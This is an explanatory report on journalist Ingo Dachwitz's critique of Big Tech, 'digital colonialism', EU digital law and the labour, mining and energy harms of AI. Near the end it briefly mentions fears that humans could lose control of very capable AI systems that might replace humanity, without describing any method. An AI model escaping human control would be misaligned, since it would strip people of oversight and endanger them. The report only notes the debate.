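# Ingo Dachwitz on Big Tech and the regulation of AI

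## Who Ingo Dachwitz is and where he argues his views

Ingo Dachwitz is a German journalist who writes about the power of large technology companies and the laws that should limit it. Since 2016 he has been an editor at netzpolitik.org, a Berlin news site on digital rights. He and Sven Hilbig wrote *Digitaler Kolonialismus* (2025), a book on how the digital economy harms poorer countries. Most of his work concerns Big Tech, which in this report means mainly Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, but also leading AI companies such as OpenAI.

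Dachwitz trained in communication science. He describes his interest as "questions of power in digitalisation" on *Ingo Dachwitz*, his speaker page for the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Germany's best-known association of hackers. The subjects listed there include data misuse, online advertising, digital election campaigns, platform regulation, lobbying and right-wing extremism in the police, but not AI. He came to AI through his interest in the trade in personal data, which helps explain why he often treats it as a question of data protection.

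He became known for his work on that trade. At the club's congress in 2023, he gave a talk called "Die Akte Xandr" (The Xandr File). Xandr was Microsoft's marketplace for advertising data, and netzpolitik.org had reported that the advertising industry sorted people into some 650,000 categories, including "Moms who shop like crazy" and one for gambling addiction. The Databroker Files followed, a series of investigations with the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk. Data brokers buy and sell personal data, often collected by apps for advertising. One data set the reporters examined held 380 million phone locations from 137 countries and involved 40,000 apps, according to the outlet's overview page, *netzpolitik.org in English*.

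According to the European Press Prize's profile *Ingo Dachwitz*, the team's work has won a Grimme Online Award and an Alternative Media Award, and he was on the prize's own 2025 shortlist. In September 2026 he and his colleague Sebastian Meineck received the Deutscher Journalistenpreis for a piece the jury called a showpiece of data-driven journalism, as netzpolitik.org reported in *Großartiges Investigativstück mit hoher gesellschaftlicher Relevanz* (2026).

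*Digitaler Kolonialismus*, published by C.H. Beck in February 2025, argues that technology companies and great powers extract labour, data and raw materials from poorer countries in ways that continue colonial relations. Hilbig, the co-author, is a legal scholar who works on digitalisation and trade policy for the Protestant aid organisation Brot für die Welt (Bread for the World). The jury of the Deutscher Sachbuchpreis, Germany's main award for non-fiction, nominated the book in 2025 and praised Dachwitz and Hilbig for dismantling "the myth of immaterial, neutral technology". According to the prize's profile of Dachwitz, the Federal Chancellery and the Protestant Church in Germany have both sought his advice on the ethics of digitalisation.

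### A news site that takes sides

Markus Beckedahl founded netzpolitik.org as a blog in 2002. It became known well beyond its usual readers in 2015, when federal prosecutors investigated Beckedahl and a colleague for treason because the site had published internal papers of the domestic intelligence service. The justice minister forced the prosecutor general into retirement over the affair. A non-profit association owns the site today.

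Readers pay for nearly all of it. According to its quarterly accounts, *Unsere Einnahmen und Ausgaben und Druck im Kessel* (2026), the association took in 228,638 euros in the third quarter of 2026, of which 218,843 euros, almost 96 percent, were donations. A single gift of 15,000 euros made up about 7 percent of those donations. The rest of the income came from sources such as a web shop, press-review royalties and interest. The association spent 297,053 euros that quarter, leaving a gap of more than 68,000 euros. Such gaps are normal for the site because about 40 percent of its donations arrive at the end of the year. Dachwitz explained this when he hosted a podcast episode on the site's finances, *Hey Leute, wir brauchen übrigens noch fast 500.000 Euro* (2026), with two colleagues who run the fundraising.

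In their November appeal, *Uns fehlen noch 477.000 Euro!* (2026), the editors promise a site without advertising, cookies or a paywall, and independence from the state, companies, parties and associations. The absence of advertising matters for a reporter who covers online advertising, since most news sites earn money from the industry he investigates. The site's independence from companies is slightly qualified by its donations page, *Die Hütte brennt! Wir gehen rein* (2026), where it also invites companies to give.

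On the same page, the editors write, unusually for a news organisation, "Wir sagen nicht, dass wir neutral sind" (we do not say that we are neutral). They add that they have a stance but report factually. Beckedahl put it more sharply ten years earlier in *Journalistische Objektivität* (2016), an interview with the Luxembourg magazine forum.lu. He said that the site is guided by the German press code but regards objectivity as an illusion, and that it reports from the perspective of digital civil rights. Staff also appear as expert witnesses against new surveillance powers, so they take part in some of the debates they cover.

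This is more likely to affect which stories Dachwitz picks and how he frames them than whether his facts are right. Outsiders can check the facts, since reporters from Bayerischer Rundfunk also worked on the location data and the site makes a point of publishing the documents it obtains, but there is no such check on his choice of stories. Readers who want the technology companies' best case, or the best case for lighter rules, will probably have to look elsewhere.

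The funding also gives the site a reason to sound the alarm. It relies on donors who give money to defend fundamental rights and want to read that someone is defending them, and its 2026 campaign ran under the slogan "The house is on fire. We're going in." That proves nothing about any single article, and the site is more open about its money than most. Its monthly behind-the-scenes podcast won a special prize for transparent journalism in 2026, as the editors announced in *Off-the-Record-Podcast erhält Auszeichnung für transparenten Journalismus* (2026). Still, this incentive is a good reason to follow his links to the original studies and legal texts.

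### Whose opinion a text contains

Dachwitz publishes in several forms, and they are not equally good evidence of what he thinks.

Dachwitz's signed commentaries are the best source for his views. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection law for online services. That afternoon netzpolitik.org published a news report on the proposal by his colleague Anna Ströbele Romero, Ströbele Romero (2026), *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*. An hour later it published Dachwitz (2026), *Eine verpasste Chance* (A Missed Opportunity), labelled "Ein Kommentar". In it he called the proposal patchwork and wished for a "Digital Advertising Act" instead. These judgements are his alone, but he supports them with other people's findings. He relies on a 570-page study of online advertising that the Commission had ordered. He also cites several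 of netzpolitik.org's own investigations, so part of the evidence comes from the same newsroom as the verdict.

News reports are weaker evidence of his opinions. For the 2025 instalment of the Databroker Files on the staff of EU institutions, for example, the team found detailed movement profiles of senior officials in location data that brokers offered for sale. The report quotes the Commission as "concerned", but the introduction to the English version also states, in the team's own words, that European data protection "is failing". The site has a declared stance, so its news reports contain such judgements too. This one belongs to a team of reporters, and it would be wrong to quote it as a personal statement by Dachwitz, even if he has since written much the same under his own name.

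Interviews need the most care, because some of the views in them belong to his guests. He co-hosts the site's podcast Off/On, which alternates between newsroom talk ("Off The Record") and conversations with guests ("On The Record"). On 24 October 2026 he published the episode *Wie geht digitale Solidarität, Aline Blankertz und Malte Engeler?* (2026), in which he talks to Blankertz and Engeler, who had written a book on overcoming capitalist technology. Both guests reject AI categorically, but Dachwitz does not say that he does. In the introduction under his name, he only calls the way people develop and use technology today "often problematic" and leaves the explanation to his guests. When somebody else interviews him, his answers are his own. In re:publica's *The business with our data with Ingo Dachwitz*, for instance, he explains to Beckedahl why practically every app funded by advertising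 is part of the problem.

Dachwitz also writes with others. In late 2025 *FIfF-Kommunikation* (2025), the journal of a German association of socially engaged computer scientists, published an article on the Commission's plans for AI and data protection by Dachwitz and Daniel Leisegang, one of the site's two editors-in-chief. As a co-author, Dachwitz is responsible for the whole text, but each sentence may not be how he would have put it alone. The same applies on a larger scale to his book with Hilbig, since Hilbig brings the concerns of an aid organisation to it.

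In *Den Datenfischern die Netze kappen*, Dachwitz, Rebiger and Fanta (2018) collected proposals for limiting the market power of Google and Facebook, from stricter data protection to breaking the companies up. They wrote that a different way of dealing with "data capitalism" was possible. But they were surveying ideas, so including break-up does not show that Dachwitz favoured it.

Publicity for his work is even weaker evidence of his views. Stadtbibliothek Bremen's announcement of the talk he gave there on 3 November 2025, *Ingo Dachwitz* (2025), includes the line "AI will not fix it". The line sounds like him, but the announcement is unsigned and presents it as a description of the book.

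### Four EU laws and the right behind them

Much of what Dachwitz defends or demands concerns four European laws. All four apply directly in every member state, and all four carry fines.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, in German DSGVO) has applied since May 2018. It covers the use of data about identifiable people and also applies to companies outside Europe that offer services to people in the EU or track their behaviour there. A company needs a legal ground for every use, such as consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest permits the use of data without consent as long as the person's rights and interests do not outweigh the company's interest. People can demand a copy of their data and, in many cases, its deletion. National authorities enforce the law and can fine companies up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

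The AI Act of 2024 imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Systems that rank job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk, and their makers must manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. Companies that develop general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have separate documentation duties. Most other AI software faces few or no new obligations.

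The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), both from 2022, regulate online platforms. The EU previously had few tools designed for this. Piétron and Staab complained in *EU gegen Big Tech*, written just after the Commission presented its first drafts, that the companies could withhold decisive information and easily afford their fines. The DSA, which covers content and users, requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content and label advertising, and bars them from targeting advertising at minors on the basis of profiles. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks they create for society, for example for elections. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

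The DMA concerns market power. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach customers. The Commission has designated all five of the largest Big Tech companies as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals or combine personal data from its different services without consent. Fines under the DMA can reach 10 percent of turnover, and 20 percent for repeated violations. In June 2026, the Berlin newspaper taz reported that the EU was considering stricter rules for the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft.

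The GDPR is backed by Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has been binding since 2009 and gives everyone the right to the protection of their personal data. Under Article 8, data must be used fairly, for specified purposes, and on the basis of consent or another ground in law, and an independent authority must supervise compliance. Lawmakers can amend the GDPR, but the EU's Court of Justice can strike down a law that violates the Charter. It did so in 2014, when it annulled a directive that had obliged telecoms companies to store everybody's connection data for at least six months.

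Lawmakers may restrict the right if the restriction has a basis in law, leaves the core of the right intact and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. Courts also have to weigh the right against others, including freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. So when Dachwitz describes a change to data protection law as an attack on fundamental rights, he is using a legal category with real consequences. But lawyers can disagree about whether a particular change violates those rights.

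### His position in brief

Dachwitz holds that a few technology companies have too much power over markets, public debate and personal data. He thinks the harms of AI follow from that power, and so from who builds and runs the systems and who profits from them. He wants binding law, with authorities that enforce it, to limit the companies. He makes the first two claims most fully in the book, jointly with Hilbig, and calls for law most plainly in the commentaries he signs alone.

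## Corporate power and digital colonialism

Dachwitz wrote about the influence of technology companies well before he wrote about colonialism. In 2020 he and Alexander Fanta, then a colleague at netzpolitik.org, published a study of how Google funds journalism. The study appeared with the Otto Brenner Foundation, which belongs to the metalworkers' union IG Metall. Google had set up a fund of 150 million euros for European news publishers in 2015, so it was funding newsrooms that report on it. This power is fairly narrow because publishers can turn the money down, whereas his book with Hilbig deals with power that whole countries find hard to escape.

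### What makes it colonial

In the introduction to *Digitaler Kolonialismus*, Dachwitz and Hilbig define digital colonialism as an attitude, a strategy and a practice by which technology companies and states gain advantages at the expense of people, states and nature in the Global South. They took the idea from researchers and activists such as Renata Ávila, a Guatemalan human rights lawyer who heads the Open Knowledge Foundation, and Michael Kwet, who writes about South Africa. They wanted to draw attention to it in Germany and to challenge the success stories of brilliant young men in garages, which the Goethe-Institut calls "Eurocentric clichés" in *Is Digital Better?*.

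Their argument starts with a description of the old colonialism. European powers conquered territory and divided it among themselves, increasing their control of the world's land from about 35 percent in 1800 to 84 percent in 1914. They enslaved Africans and shipped them across the Atlantic, and millions died on the way. They developed supposed knowledge, including racial theories, that presented all this as a civilising mission. They also built a one-sided system of world trade in which governments worked with private companies such as the British East India Company.

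Dachwitz and Hilbig argue that much of this outlasted colonial rule. They draw on Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, whom they credit with the word "neo-colonialism". Nkrumah argued in 1966 that the newly independent African states were formally sovereign but had so little room to act that colonialism was continuing by other means. Many had arbitrary borders, little industry and economies designed to export raw materials and import manufactured goods. Foreign powers propped up some of their leaders and helped to overthrow others. As a modern example, Dachwitz and Hilbig mention the Covid-19 vaccines, which companies sold to the highest-bidding states while many people in poorer countries went without.

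The authors then turn to technology, where they think colonialism is at work in two ways. An economic order with colonial roots created the conditions for the rise of the technology companies, and these companies, together with the governments that support them, now reinforce that order. In the authors' comparison of old and new practices, companies occupy digital space instead of land, have people dig for battery metals instead of gold, profit from surveillance instead of raw violence, and use badly paid data workers instead of slaves. They also see a successor to the civilising mission in the promise that connectivity and AI will let poor countries catch up with rich ones or overtake them.

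It is easier to show that the companies reinforce this order than that they owe their rise to it. American venture capital, military research money and a large, rich home market explain much of Silicon Valley's success. Facebook, for example, first spread among American students, long before it had many users in Africa.

In this account, states do more than help tech companies. The book's subtitle, which the Deutscher Sachbuchpreis translates as "How Tech Firms And Superpowers Are Carving Up The World Between Them", gives the two equal weight. The authors call American Big Tech the "spearhead" of digital colonialism, but they also devote a chapter to the rivalry between the United States and China. European powers colonised parts of China from the mid-19th century, but the authors write that China now increasingly acts as a neo-colonial power itself by dominating the market for raw materials,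 making other countries dependent through debt-financed infrastructure and exporting surveillance products. They are almost as critical of the EU, which promises a fairer "third way" between American and Chinese tech capitalism. They see little of that promise in its raw materials strategy, its infrastructure programme Global Gateway or the surveillance technology at its borders.

### Data as knowledge for ruling

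Companies can collect data on such a scale because so many people depend on their software. *Der koloniale Bumerang im digitalen Kolonialismus*, a student paper by Burghard from Paderborn University that draws closely on the book, lists the market shares that Dachwitz and Hilbig give. Microsoft and Apple supply 89 percent of PC operating systems, Google and Apple supply 99 percent of mobile operating systems, and Google and Microsoft handle 91 percent of web searches.

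The authors compare the use of data with the colonial trade in raw materials. Companies extract data all over the world and store it in the Global North. Workers in the Global South prepare and analyse it. The large technology companies then make money from it, mainly through personalised advertising and increasingly through AI. Little of the profit reaches the countries at the start of the chain, partly because the companies avoid taxes. The authors put Africa's losses from tax avoidance in 2022 at an estimated 88.6 billion dollars, but that figure covers tax avoidance in general and does not separate out the technology companies' share.

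Dachwitz and Hilbig acknowledge that Big Tech takes data from Europeans too, which could count against calling the practice colonial. They write that Europe is also above all a "data mine" for Big Tech, but argue that the EU can at least try to restrain the companies with the GDPR and its platform laws. Many states in the Global South cannot, they argue, because their markets are too small to matter to the companies and their institutions are weak. This is plausible for many countries but not for all. Brazil blocked Elon Musk's platform X nationwide in 2024, and the company eventually complied with the court's orders and paid its fines, as Burghard recounts. Brazil is a former colony, but its market of more than 200 million people gave it leverage over X, just as the size of the EU's market gives it leverage over Google.

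The chapter's more original idea is that data and AI are a colonial form of *Herrschaftswissen*, knowledge that serves rule. Colonial powers had to control huge territories with few troops and little understanding of their inhabitants. According to the chapter, they did so by describing the unfamiliar world in their own categories. For instance, they repeatedly redrew administrative districts. Once officials had sorted people and places this way, they could tax, police and move them.

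On this view, data gives today's companies a comparable power because other people base far-reaching decisions on it. A company that sorts people into groups decides which facts about them count. If a lender or an authority relies on those groups, the sorting affects people who had no say in it, whether or not it was accurate. This argument doesn't depend on who owns the data or how much money it brings in. It also explains why the authors treat AI as part of the same problem. They describe AI systems as tools that look for patterns in data and derive assumptions and predictions from them, with people choosing both the data and the purpose.

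Burghard, drawing on other sources, makes a good historical case for the comparison. British colonial officials developed a way of classifying fingerprints in the second half of the 19th century, and in the 1880s fingerprints appeared in official documents in India. Police forces, border posts and immigration offices around the world later adopted the method. More recently, the UN refugee agency has used iris scanners in its camps, where refugees who refuse the scan get no aid.

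The book's own example, Cambridge Analytica, is weaker. The firm, which used Facebook data in the 2016 American election, and its parent company SCL had earlier tried out their methods on elections in Trinidad and Tobago, Kenya and Nigeria. This shows that companies experiment where oversight is weak, but not that the profiles gave the firm much power over voters, which many political scientists doubt.

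### Cables and satellites

Control of infrastructure is a more tangible form of power, because the owner of a network can decide who gets connected and on what terms. The book's chapter on infrastructure covers undersea cables and satellites. Companies from the Global North own much of the cable network, and its routes still reflect what colonial powers needed. In a 2023 master's thesis that Burghard quotes, Maria Knaub writes that those powers had little interest in linking African countries with each other overland.

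The satellite part is about a network without a colonial past. FIfF reprinted ten pages of it in its journal in late 2025. Musk's rocket company SpaceX runs Starlink, and Amazon is building a competitor, Project Kuiper, since renamed Amazon Leo. Both provide internet access through large fleets of small satellites in low orbits.

Steve Song, a South African infrastructure expert, calculated that it would cost Starlink about 19 billion dollars to build and launch the 12,000 satellites it was planning. Because each lasts only about five years, the company would also have to spend 3.9 billion dollars a year to replace 2,400 of them. Hardly anyone besides Musk and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos can raise that much money, and the first company to build such a fleet may be impossible to catch.

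Daniel Voelsen of the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, a think tank that advises the German government, explained how satellite networks would change the internet. Many competing telecoms companies own the network on the ground, and they have an interest in coordinating and developing common standards because they depend on each other. A satellite company controls its whole network and has much less need to coordinate with others. Starlink's terms of service even contain a clause for customers on Mars, which declares Mars a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority.

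The war in Ukraine showed what it means to depend on such a company. In February 2022, Musk switched on Starlink there within twelve hours of a Ukrainian minister's public appeal. Later that year he refused to activate it for a drone attack on Russia's Black Sea fleet, then forbade its use in offensive operations altogether. After that, the United States bought 400 to 500 terminals for Ukraine on terms that prevent anyone from restricting them. Germany and Taiwan decided not to work with Starlink because they found Musk too unpredictable, and the EU decided to build its own satellite fleet.

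None of this is specific to the Global South. There, the authors object instead that most people will never be able to afford satellite internet. In Paraguay a terminal costs 500 dollars and the subscription 52 dollars a month, about twice the price of a ground-based connection. Jonathan Hillman, an American policy adviser, estimates that people in an average African village could pay two or three dollars each. The satellites would then mainly connect wealthy people in remote places. Song adds that the companies invest nothing locally in most countries, and he regards their promise to close the digital divide as a pretext.

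These two criticisms don't fit together well. If hardly anyone in rural Nigeria can buy Starlink, the company has little hold there. Dependence would only come later, if prices fell and governments gave up on laying cables. The figures in the excerpt are also out of date. Starlink had 3 million users in May 2024, far short of the 20 million it had promised investors for 2022, and the authors cite a Morgan Stanley forecast that it would make no profit before 2031. Starlink has since grown well beyond 3 million users, which makes the authors' doubts about the business look exaggerated and their worry about a single dominant company better founded than when they wrote.

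### Is Europe a colony too?

German politicians have adopted the phrase "digital colonialism" to describe the position of their own country and Europe. Wolfram Weimer, the conservative minister of state for culture, used it at the opening of the 2025 Frankfurt Book Fair to describe AI companies training their models on European works without permission. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, and the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's association of computer scientists, have also described Europe or Germany as a digital colony. Hilbig and Dachwitz (2026) objected to this usage in *Nein, Europa ist keine Kolonie von Big Tech* (No, Europe Is Not a Colony of Big Tech), a guest essay published by netzpolitik.org on 7 October 2026.

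They don't dispute that Europe is dependent. Google has about 80 percent of the search market, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google share three quarters of the world's cloud business. Germany's federal government pays at least a billion euros a year for Microsoft licences. Three weeks later, a study of key technologies found that this dependence is growing, as taz's *Europas digitale Abhängigkeit wächst* (2026) reports.

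They reject the label mainly because Europe profits from digital colonialism. European companies are among those that mine cobalt in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which the EU made a strategic raw materials partner in 2023 despite well-documented abuses. European outsourcing firms make money from data work, and European manufacturers sell surveillance technology. Consumers benefit as well. The number of digital devices per person in Western Europe rose by about two thirds, from 5.6 in 2018 to 9.4 in 2023 (the authors call this almost a doubling). They conclude that presenting Europe as a victim denies historical injustice.

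They also call Europe's position *selbstverschuldete Unmündigkeit*, or self-inflicted immaturity. The phrase comes from Immanuel Kant, who defined enlightenment as the way out of this condition. In their view, calling Europe a colony hides the fact that there is a way out. According to the book's introduction, they first want Europeans to stop looking away and say openly where their prosperity rests on exploitation elsewhere. They also call for a fundamental change of thinking in the economy, work, trade and politics.

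The point about self-infliction is the stronger of the two arguments. Europe can exploit others and still be exploited itself. Ireland, for example, supplied the British Empire with soldiers and officials while under British rule. But colonies did not choose their rulers, whereas European governments signed their contracts with Microsoft and can let them expire.

Ávila sees this differently, although she wrote the book's afterword. In *Digital Colonialism* (2026), an interview with Hashemi for the *Green European Journal*, she said that digital colonialism had "never been a Global South vs Global North issue" for her, and called it a problem of the one percent against the other 99. She says Europeans and North Americans feel very uncomfortable being described as colonised by a small group of people in California, and believe that their laws and institutions protect them. She thinks they are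 wrong because the companies are wiping out their culture and way of life too. In an earlier definition, quoted by Burghard, she wrote that "technology empires" now dominate the world instead of states. Dachwitz and Hilbig blame governments much more than she does.

She also has less faith in law. She told Hashemi that regulating Big Tech is like putting on a helmet and a safety vest in a building that is about to collapse. She thinks Europe should instead decouple from the companies and use simpler technology that can stay local and accountable, and that civil society should take the companies to court. This challenges Dachwitz in particular, who places much of his hope in binding rules.

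Ávila asks who controls the technology, and in that respect civil servants in Berlin and Nairobi are in a similar position. But they have little in common when it comes to who bears the technology's burdens and who benefits from it, which is what Dachwitz and Hilbig ask, so "colony" is a misleading word for Europe.

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, two scholars of media and communication, are closer to Ávila. They define what they call "data colonialism" as "an emerging social order" for the appropriation of human life through data, in a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024). When their book *Data Grab* came out in 2024, they told Anna D’Alton of the LSE Review of Books that the old colonialism seized land, resources and human labour, and that the new one is another attempt to seize the world's resources for the benefit of elites, this time data about people's lives. Like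 Dachwitz and Hilbig, they think colonisers need a civilising story, and they count the claim that AI is cleverer than human beings among today's versions.

Under this definition, anyone with a smartphone can be colonised, whether they live in Munich or Manila. Dachwitz and Hilbig reject that approach in their introduction, without naming Couldry and Mejias. They say some writers use colonialism mainly as a metaphor for a universal exploitation that affects everyone equally, which plays down the North's continuing material exploitation of the South. "Metaphor" is a little unfair to Couldry and Mejias, who mean an actual social order. The underlying disagreement is about what matters most in colonialism. For Couldry and Mejias it is the taking of a new resource, and for Dachwitz and Hilbig it is the relationship between particular parts of the world. Couldry and Mejias therefore make data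 their whole subject, while Dachwitz and Hilbig give it one chapter, alongside labour, raw materials, repression and infrastructure.

### Colonialism without conquest

An obvious objection to both versions is that no technology company has conquered anybody. The East India Company had its own army, collected taxes and governed millions of people, and Google does none of this. In the authors' pairs of old and new practices, the new ones tend to lack the violence of the old. A badly paid data worker, unlike a slave, can resign. "Monopoly" already describes the companies' power over markets, and "exploitation" describes how they treat workers, so a sceptic could say that "colonialism" merely adds outrage.

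Like Nkrumah, the authors argue that colonialism can outlast formal independence. They write that the tools have changed but the exploitation of people and nature has stayed the same.

This is a reasonable answer, and it makes the thesis easier to test, because we can check whether the colonial past explains things that monopoly does not. In some cases it does. Monopoly can explain why Google earns so much from advertising, but not why Congo exports its cobalt and leaves the profitable processing to others, or why cables tend to run around Africa rather than across it. Breaking up the monopolies also wouldn't change much for the data workers, because if Google were split into four companies, each could still hire the same outsourcing company in Nairobi at the same wages.

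Other cases, including some in the book, fit less well. The people Amazon employed to listen to recordings from its smart speakers worked in Romania and the United States as well as in Costa Rica and India. Australia, a rich country, is one of the largest producers of lithium. China went from a partly colonised country to a digital great power within a few generations. Low wages, weak institutions and small markets explain these cases better than colonial history does. The authors admit that their focus on companies and great powers leaves hardly any room for digital success stories from the Global South, which could count against their argument.

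The word therefore explains most about physical things, such as mines and cables, and least about satellites and cloud services, where Germany's problem is much the same as Kenya's. Using it instead of "global inequality" also makes a claim about who caused the inequality and who might owe something for it. People can accept that claim even if they think market power explains most of what the companies do today.

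## How he describes the harms of AI

Dachwitz's fullest accounts of the harms of AI are the book he wrote with Hilbig and an essay adapted from it. Both deal with harm that people are already suffering, mostly in the Global South. The book's first chapter is about the workers behind AI, and later chapters cover data, raw materials and state repression. On each topic, Dachwitz and Hilbig ask who profits and who is harmed.

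### The people who train the machines

The first chapter of *Digitaler Kolonialismus* begins outside an office building on the edge of Nairobi, with a young Kenyan whom the authors call William. He used to work there for Sama, an American outsourcing company that markets itself as an "ethical AI company". Sama employs people mainly in countries such as Kenya, Uganda, India and Costa Rica. Almost all its customers are from the Global North and have included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

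William did data work. A program meant to recognise cats needs millions of pictures that people have labelled "cat". William began by marking road signs, trees and vehicles in street scenes for self-driving cars, then worked on ChatGPT. To train the chatbot not to produce violent or abusive text, OpenAI needed examples of such text, sorted by type. Workers in Nairobi read and classified many thousands of pages about rape, executions and child abuse. William led a team that dealt mainly with sexual content, and he told the authors that the descriptions of sexual violence still trouble him.

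Nathan Nkunzimana, another former Sama employee, checked posts on Facebook and Instagram. He had lost his job in Kenya during the pandemic and returned to Burundi, where he saw Sama's advertisement and bought a plane ticket back to Nairobi. Nobody explained the work to him when he applied. He became suspicious when he had to sign a confidentiality agreement that forbade him to discuss the work even with his wife. After four weeks of training, he joined the moderators working on live cases and heard them screaming and crying. He did the job for two years and says he lost his faith in humanity for a time.

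Nkunzimana took this job before he knew what it involved, and the confidentiality agreement stopped him from warning the next applicant. This weakens the argument a defender of outsourcing could make, that he flew to another country for the job, so it was presumably the best he could find.

Outsourcing also shifts responsibility. The technology company orders the work and uses the results, but Sama is the employer, so a worker who wants better pay or psychological help has to start with Sama. William, who calls this arrangement digital colonialism, asks when the companies that earn billions from such work will have to answer for it. The authors think the way people talk about AI helps these companies too. They explain in a footnote that they always think of "AI" in quotation marks, because the myth of a machine that acts by itself suits everyone who wants to hide their own responsibility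 for developing, selling or using it. William similarly dislikes the term "click work" because it makes his job sound like a few clicks of a mouse.

According to the authors, millions of people do this kind of work. They take the term "ghost work" from the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, and use research by Marion Coville, Antonio Casilli and Paola Tubaro to show at which stages workers are involved. Many prepare training data. Others check results, including some 16,000 people who rate Google's search results. Some do work that customers believe a machine is doing. Amazon, for example, ran shops without checkouts in which cameras and sensors were supposed to register each purchase. The news site The Information reported that people had to check 70 percent of these purchases by hand in 2022, although the target was 5 percent, and that Amazon used more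 than 1,000 workers in India for this. When netzpolitik.org asked, Amazon did not dispute the figures, but said it was dropping the system because customers wanted to see their receipts.

The two men's accounts of the most disturbing work at one company are detailed and believable, and they show how some of the richest companies in the world bought that work. But accounts from one company cannot show how common such conditions are among millions of workers, many of whom label road signs or rate search results.

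### "AI will not fix it"

The chapter's motto is "AI will fix this", which the authors attribute to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In 2018 he had to answer questions in the US Senate about stolen data, hate speech and propaganda on Facebook. The Washington Post counted more than 30 references to AI in his testimony. He promised that in five to ten years AI could deal with such content by itself.

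Seven years later, Dachwitz and Hilbig answer, "AI did not fix it". (The Bremen library's announcement quotes the line as "AI will not fix it".) Meta said it employed about 15,000 human moderators, more than ever before. Dachwitz and Hilbig explain that the difference between a threat and a joke, or between propaganda and a quotation from it, often depends on context, which is hard for machines to interpret. They add that under the rule of law, courts, not algorithms, are supposed to decide what artistic freedom covers.

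Their verdict came a little early, since Zuckerberg's ten years last until 2028. Language models now understand context much better than the software of 2018 did, and may well take over most of this work. The book also adopts the description of chatbots as "stochastic parrots", which string together plausible sentences without understanding them. That view was already contested, and it poorly describes current systems, which carry out long tasks on their own.

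However, the argument about power would hold even if AI could replace the moderators in Nairobi. They would lose their jobs and still have their memories of the work, and Meta would still decide what three billion people may post. Zuckerberg's promise also let him answer questions about present harm by talking about a future product.

### Mines, power stations and scrap heaps

Dachwitz and Hilbig (2025) attack the claim by companies and governments that digital technology will help save the climate. Their essay on the material side of AI, *Mythos grüne Digitalisierung* (The Myth of Green Digitalisation), appeared in the monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* in September 2025.

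They begin with data centres, which used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, almost as much as France. In Germany their consumption rose from 12 terawatt-hours in 2014 to 20 in 2024, while the city of Berlin used 12.3. Google's water consumption grew by 78 percent in three years, to 30.8 billion litres in 2024. Companies use efficiency gains to produce and sell more, which economists call the rebound effect, so consumption has kept growing.

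The authors' best example of corporate power is Omaha, Nebraska, where Google's 3.4-billion-dollar investment in data centres helped to change the region's energy policy. To meet the extra demand, the local electricity supplier got permission to run a coal-fired power station until 2026 instead of closing it in 2023. By contrast, Ireland stopped new data centres for Amazon and Microsoft in 2022 because the grid operator feared shortages, and Singapore imposed a moratorium in 2019.

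One of their figures deserves some suspicion. They cite a calculation by the Washington Post and the University of California that ChatGPT uses 519 millilitres of water to generate 100 words. They also write that ChatGPT had about 180 million users in mid-2024. If each user had received one 100-word answer a day, ChatGPT would have used about 34 billion litres a year, more than Google reported for all its services. Either the estimate is too high for typical use or it includes water that company reports leave out, such as water used to cool power stations.

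Mining shows the power relations most clearly. Almost three quarters of the world's cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 62 million people live on less than 2.15 dollars a day. Congolese companies run none of the country's 19 industrial copper and cobalt mines and are minority owners at most. Chinese companies hold most of the shares in 15 of them, the Swiss group Glencore in two and the Kazakh group ERG in two. Nearly all the profitable processing takes place abroad, about 65 percent of it in China. Non-governmental organisations report deadly working conditions, pollution and land grabs, and observers believe several thousand children work in mining.

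The authors explain that this continues because nobody makes technology companies, traders or mine operators pay for the damage, so it is cheapest for all of them to leave the costs with the local population. As with outsourcing in Nairobi, every company in the supply chain can blame the next one.

Electronic waste travels in the other direction. People worldwide threw away 10.5 million tonnes of smartphones, laptops, screens and similar devices in 2022, 30 percent more than in 2010. Industrialised countries produced an average of 3.25 kilograms per person, compared with 0.21 in the least developed countries. Much of the waste ends up, usually illegally, on dumps such as Agbogbloshie in Ghana's capital, Accra, where workers without protective clothing burn it to extract the copper. The authors write that 13 million women and 18 million children worked on such dumps in 2021, citing the World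 Health Organization (WHO). That overstates the WHO's figures, which covered women in all informal waste work and children in all informal industry.

Much of this harm comes from digital technology in general, although the essay's subtitle is about AI. Cobalt goes into batteries for phones, laptops and, above all, electric cars. The waste figures cover consumer devices, and the 415 terawatt-hours include video streaming and office software. The authors name other materials for the most advanced AI chips, such as gallium and germanium, but they don't describe how people mine them.

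Some of the damage also falls outside the Global South. The authors themselves say that most data centres are in industrialised countries, so the immediate strain on power grids falls on places like Nebraska and Ireland. Data centres harm poorer countries mainly through climate change, to which AI has so far contributed a small part.

### Extinction and other future harms

Many AI researchers worry more about harms that have not happened yet, above all that people could lose control of very capable systems, which could wipe out humanity. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

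Dachwitz does not appear to have published a signed statement on this call or on the risk of extinction. The closest thing is a passage in the book, where the authors write that anyone listening to Zuckerberg, Elon Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might think humanity was close to building machines that think and act independently. The only disagreement, they write, seems to be whether this is a beautiful dream or a nightmare in which superintelligent robots threaten humanity. They say William asks instead about fair pay, psychological help and accountability.

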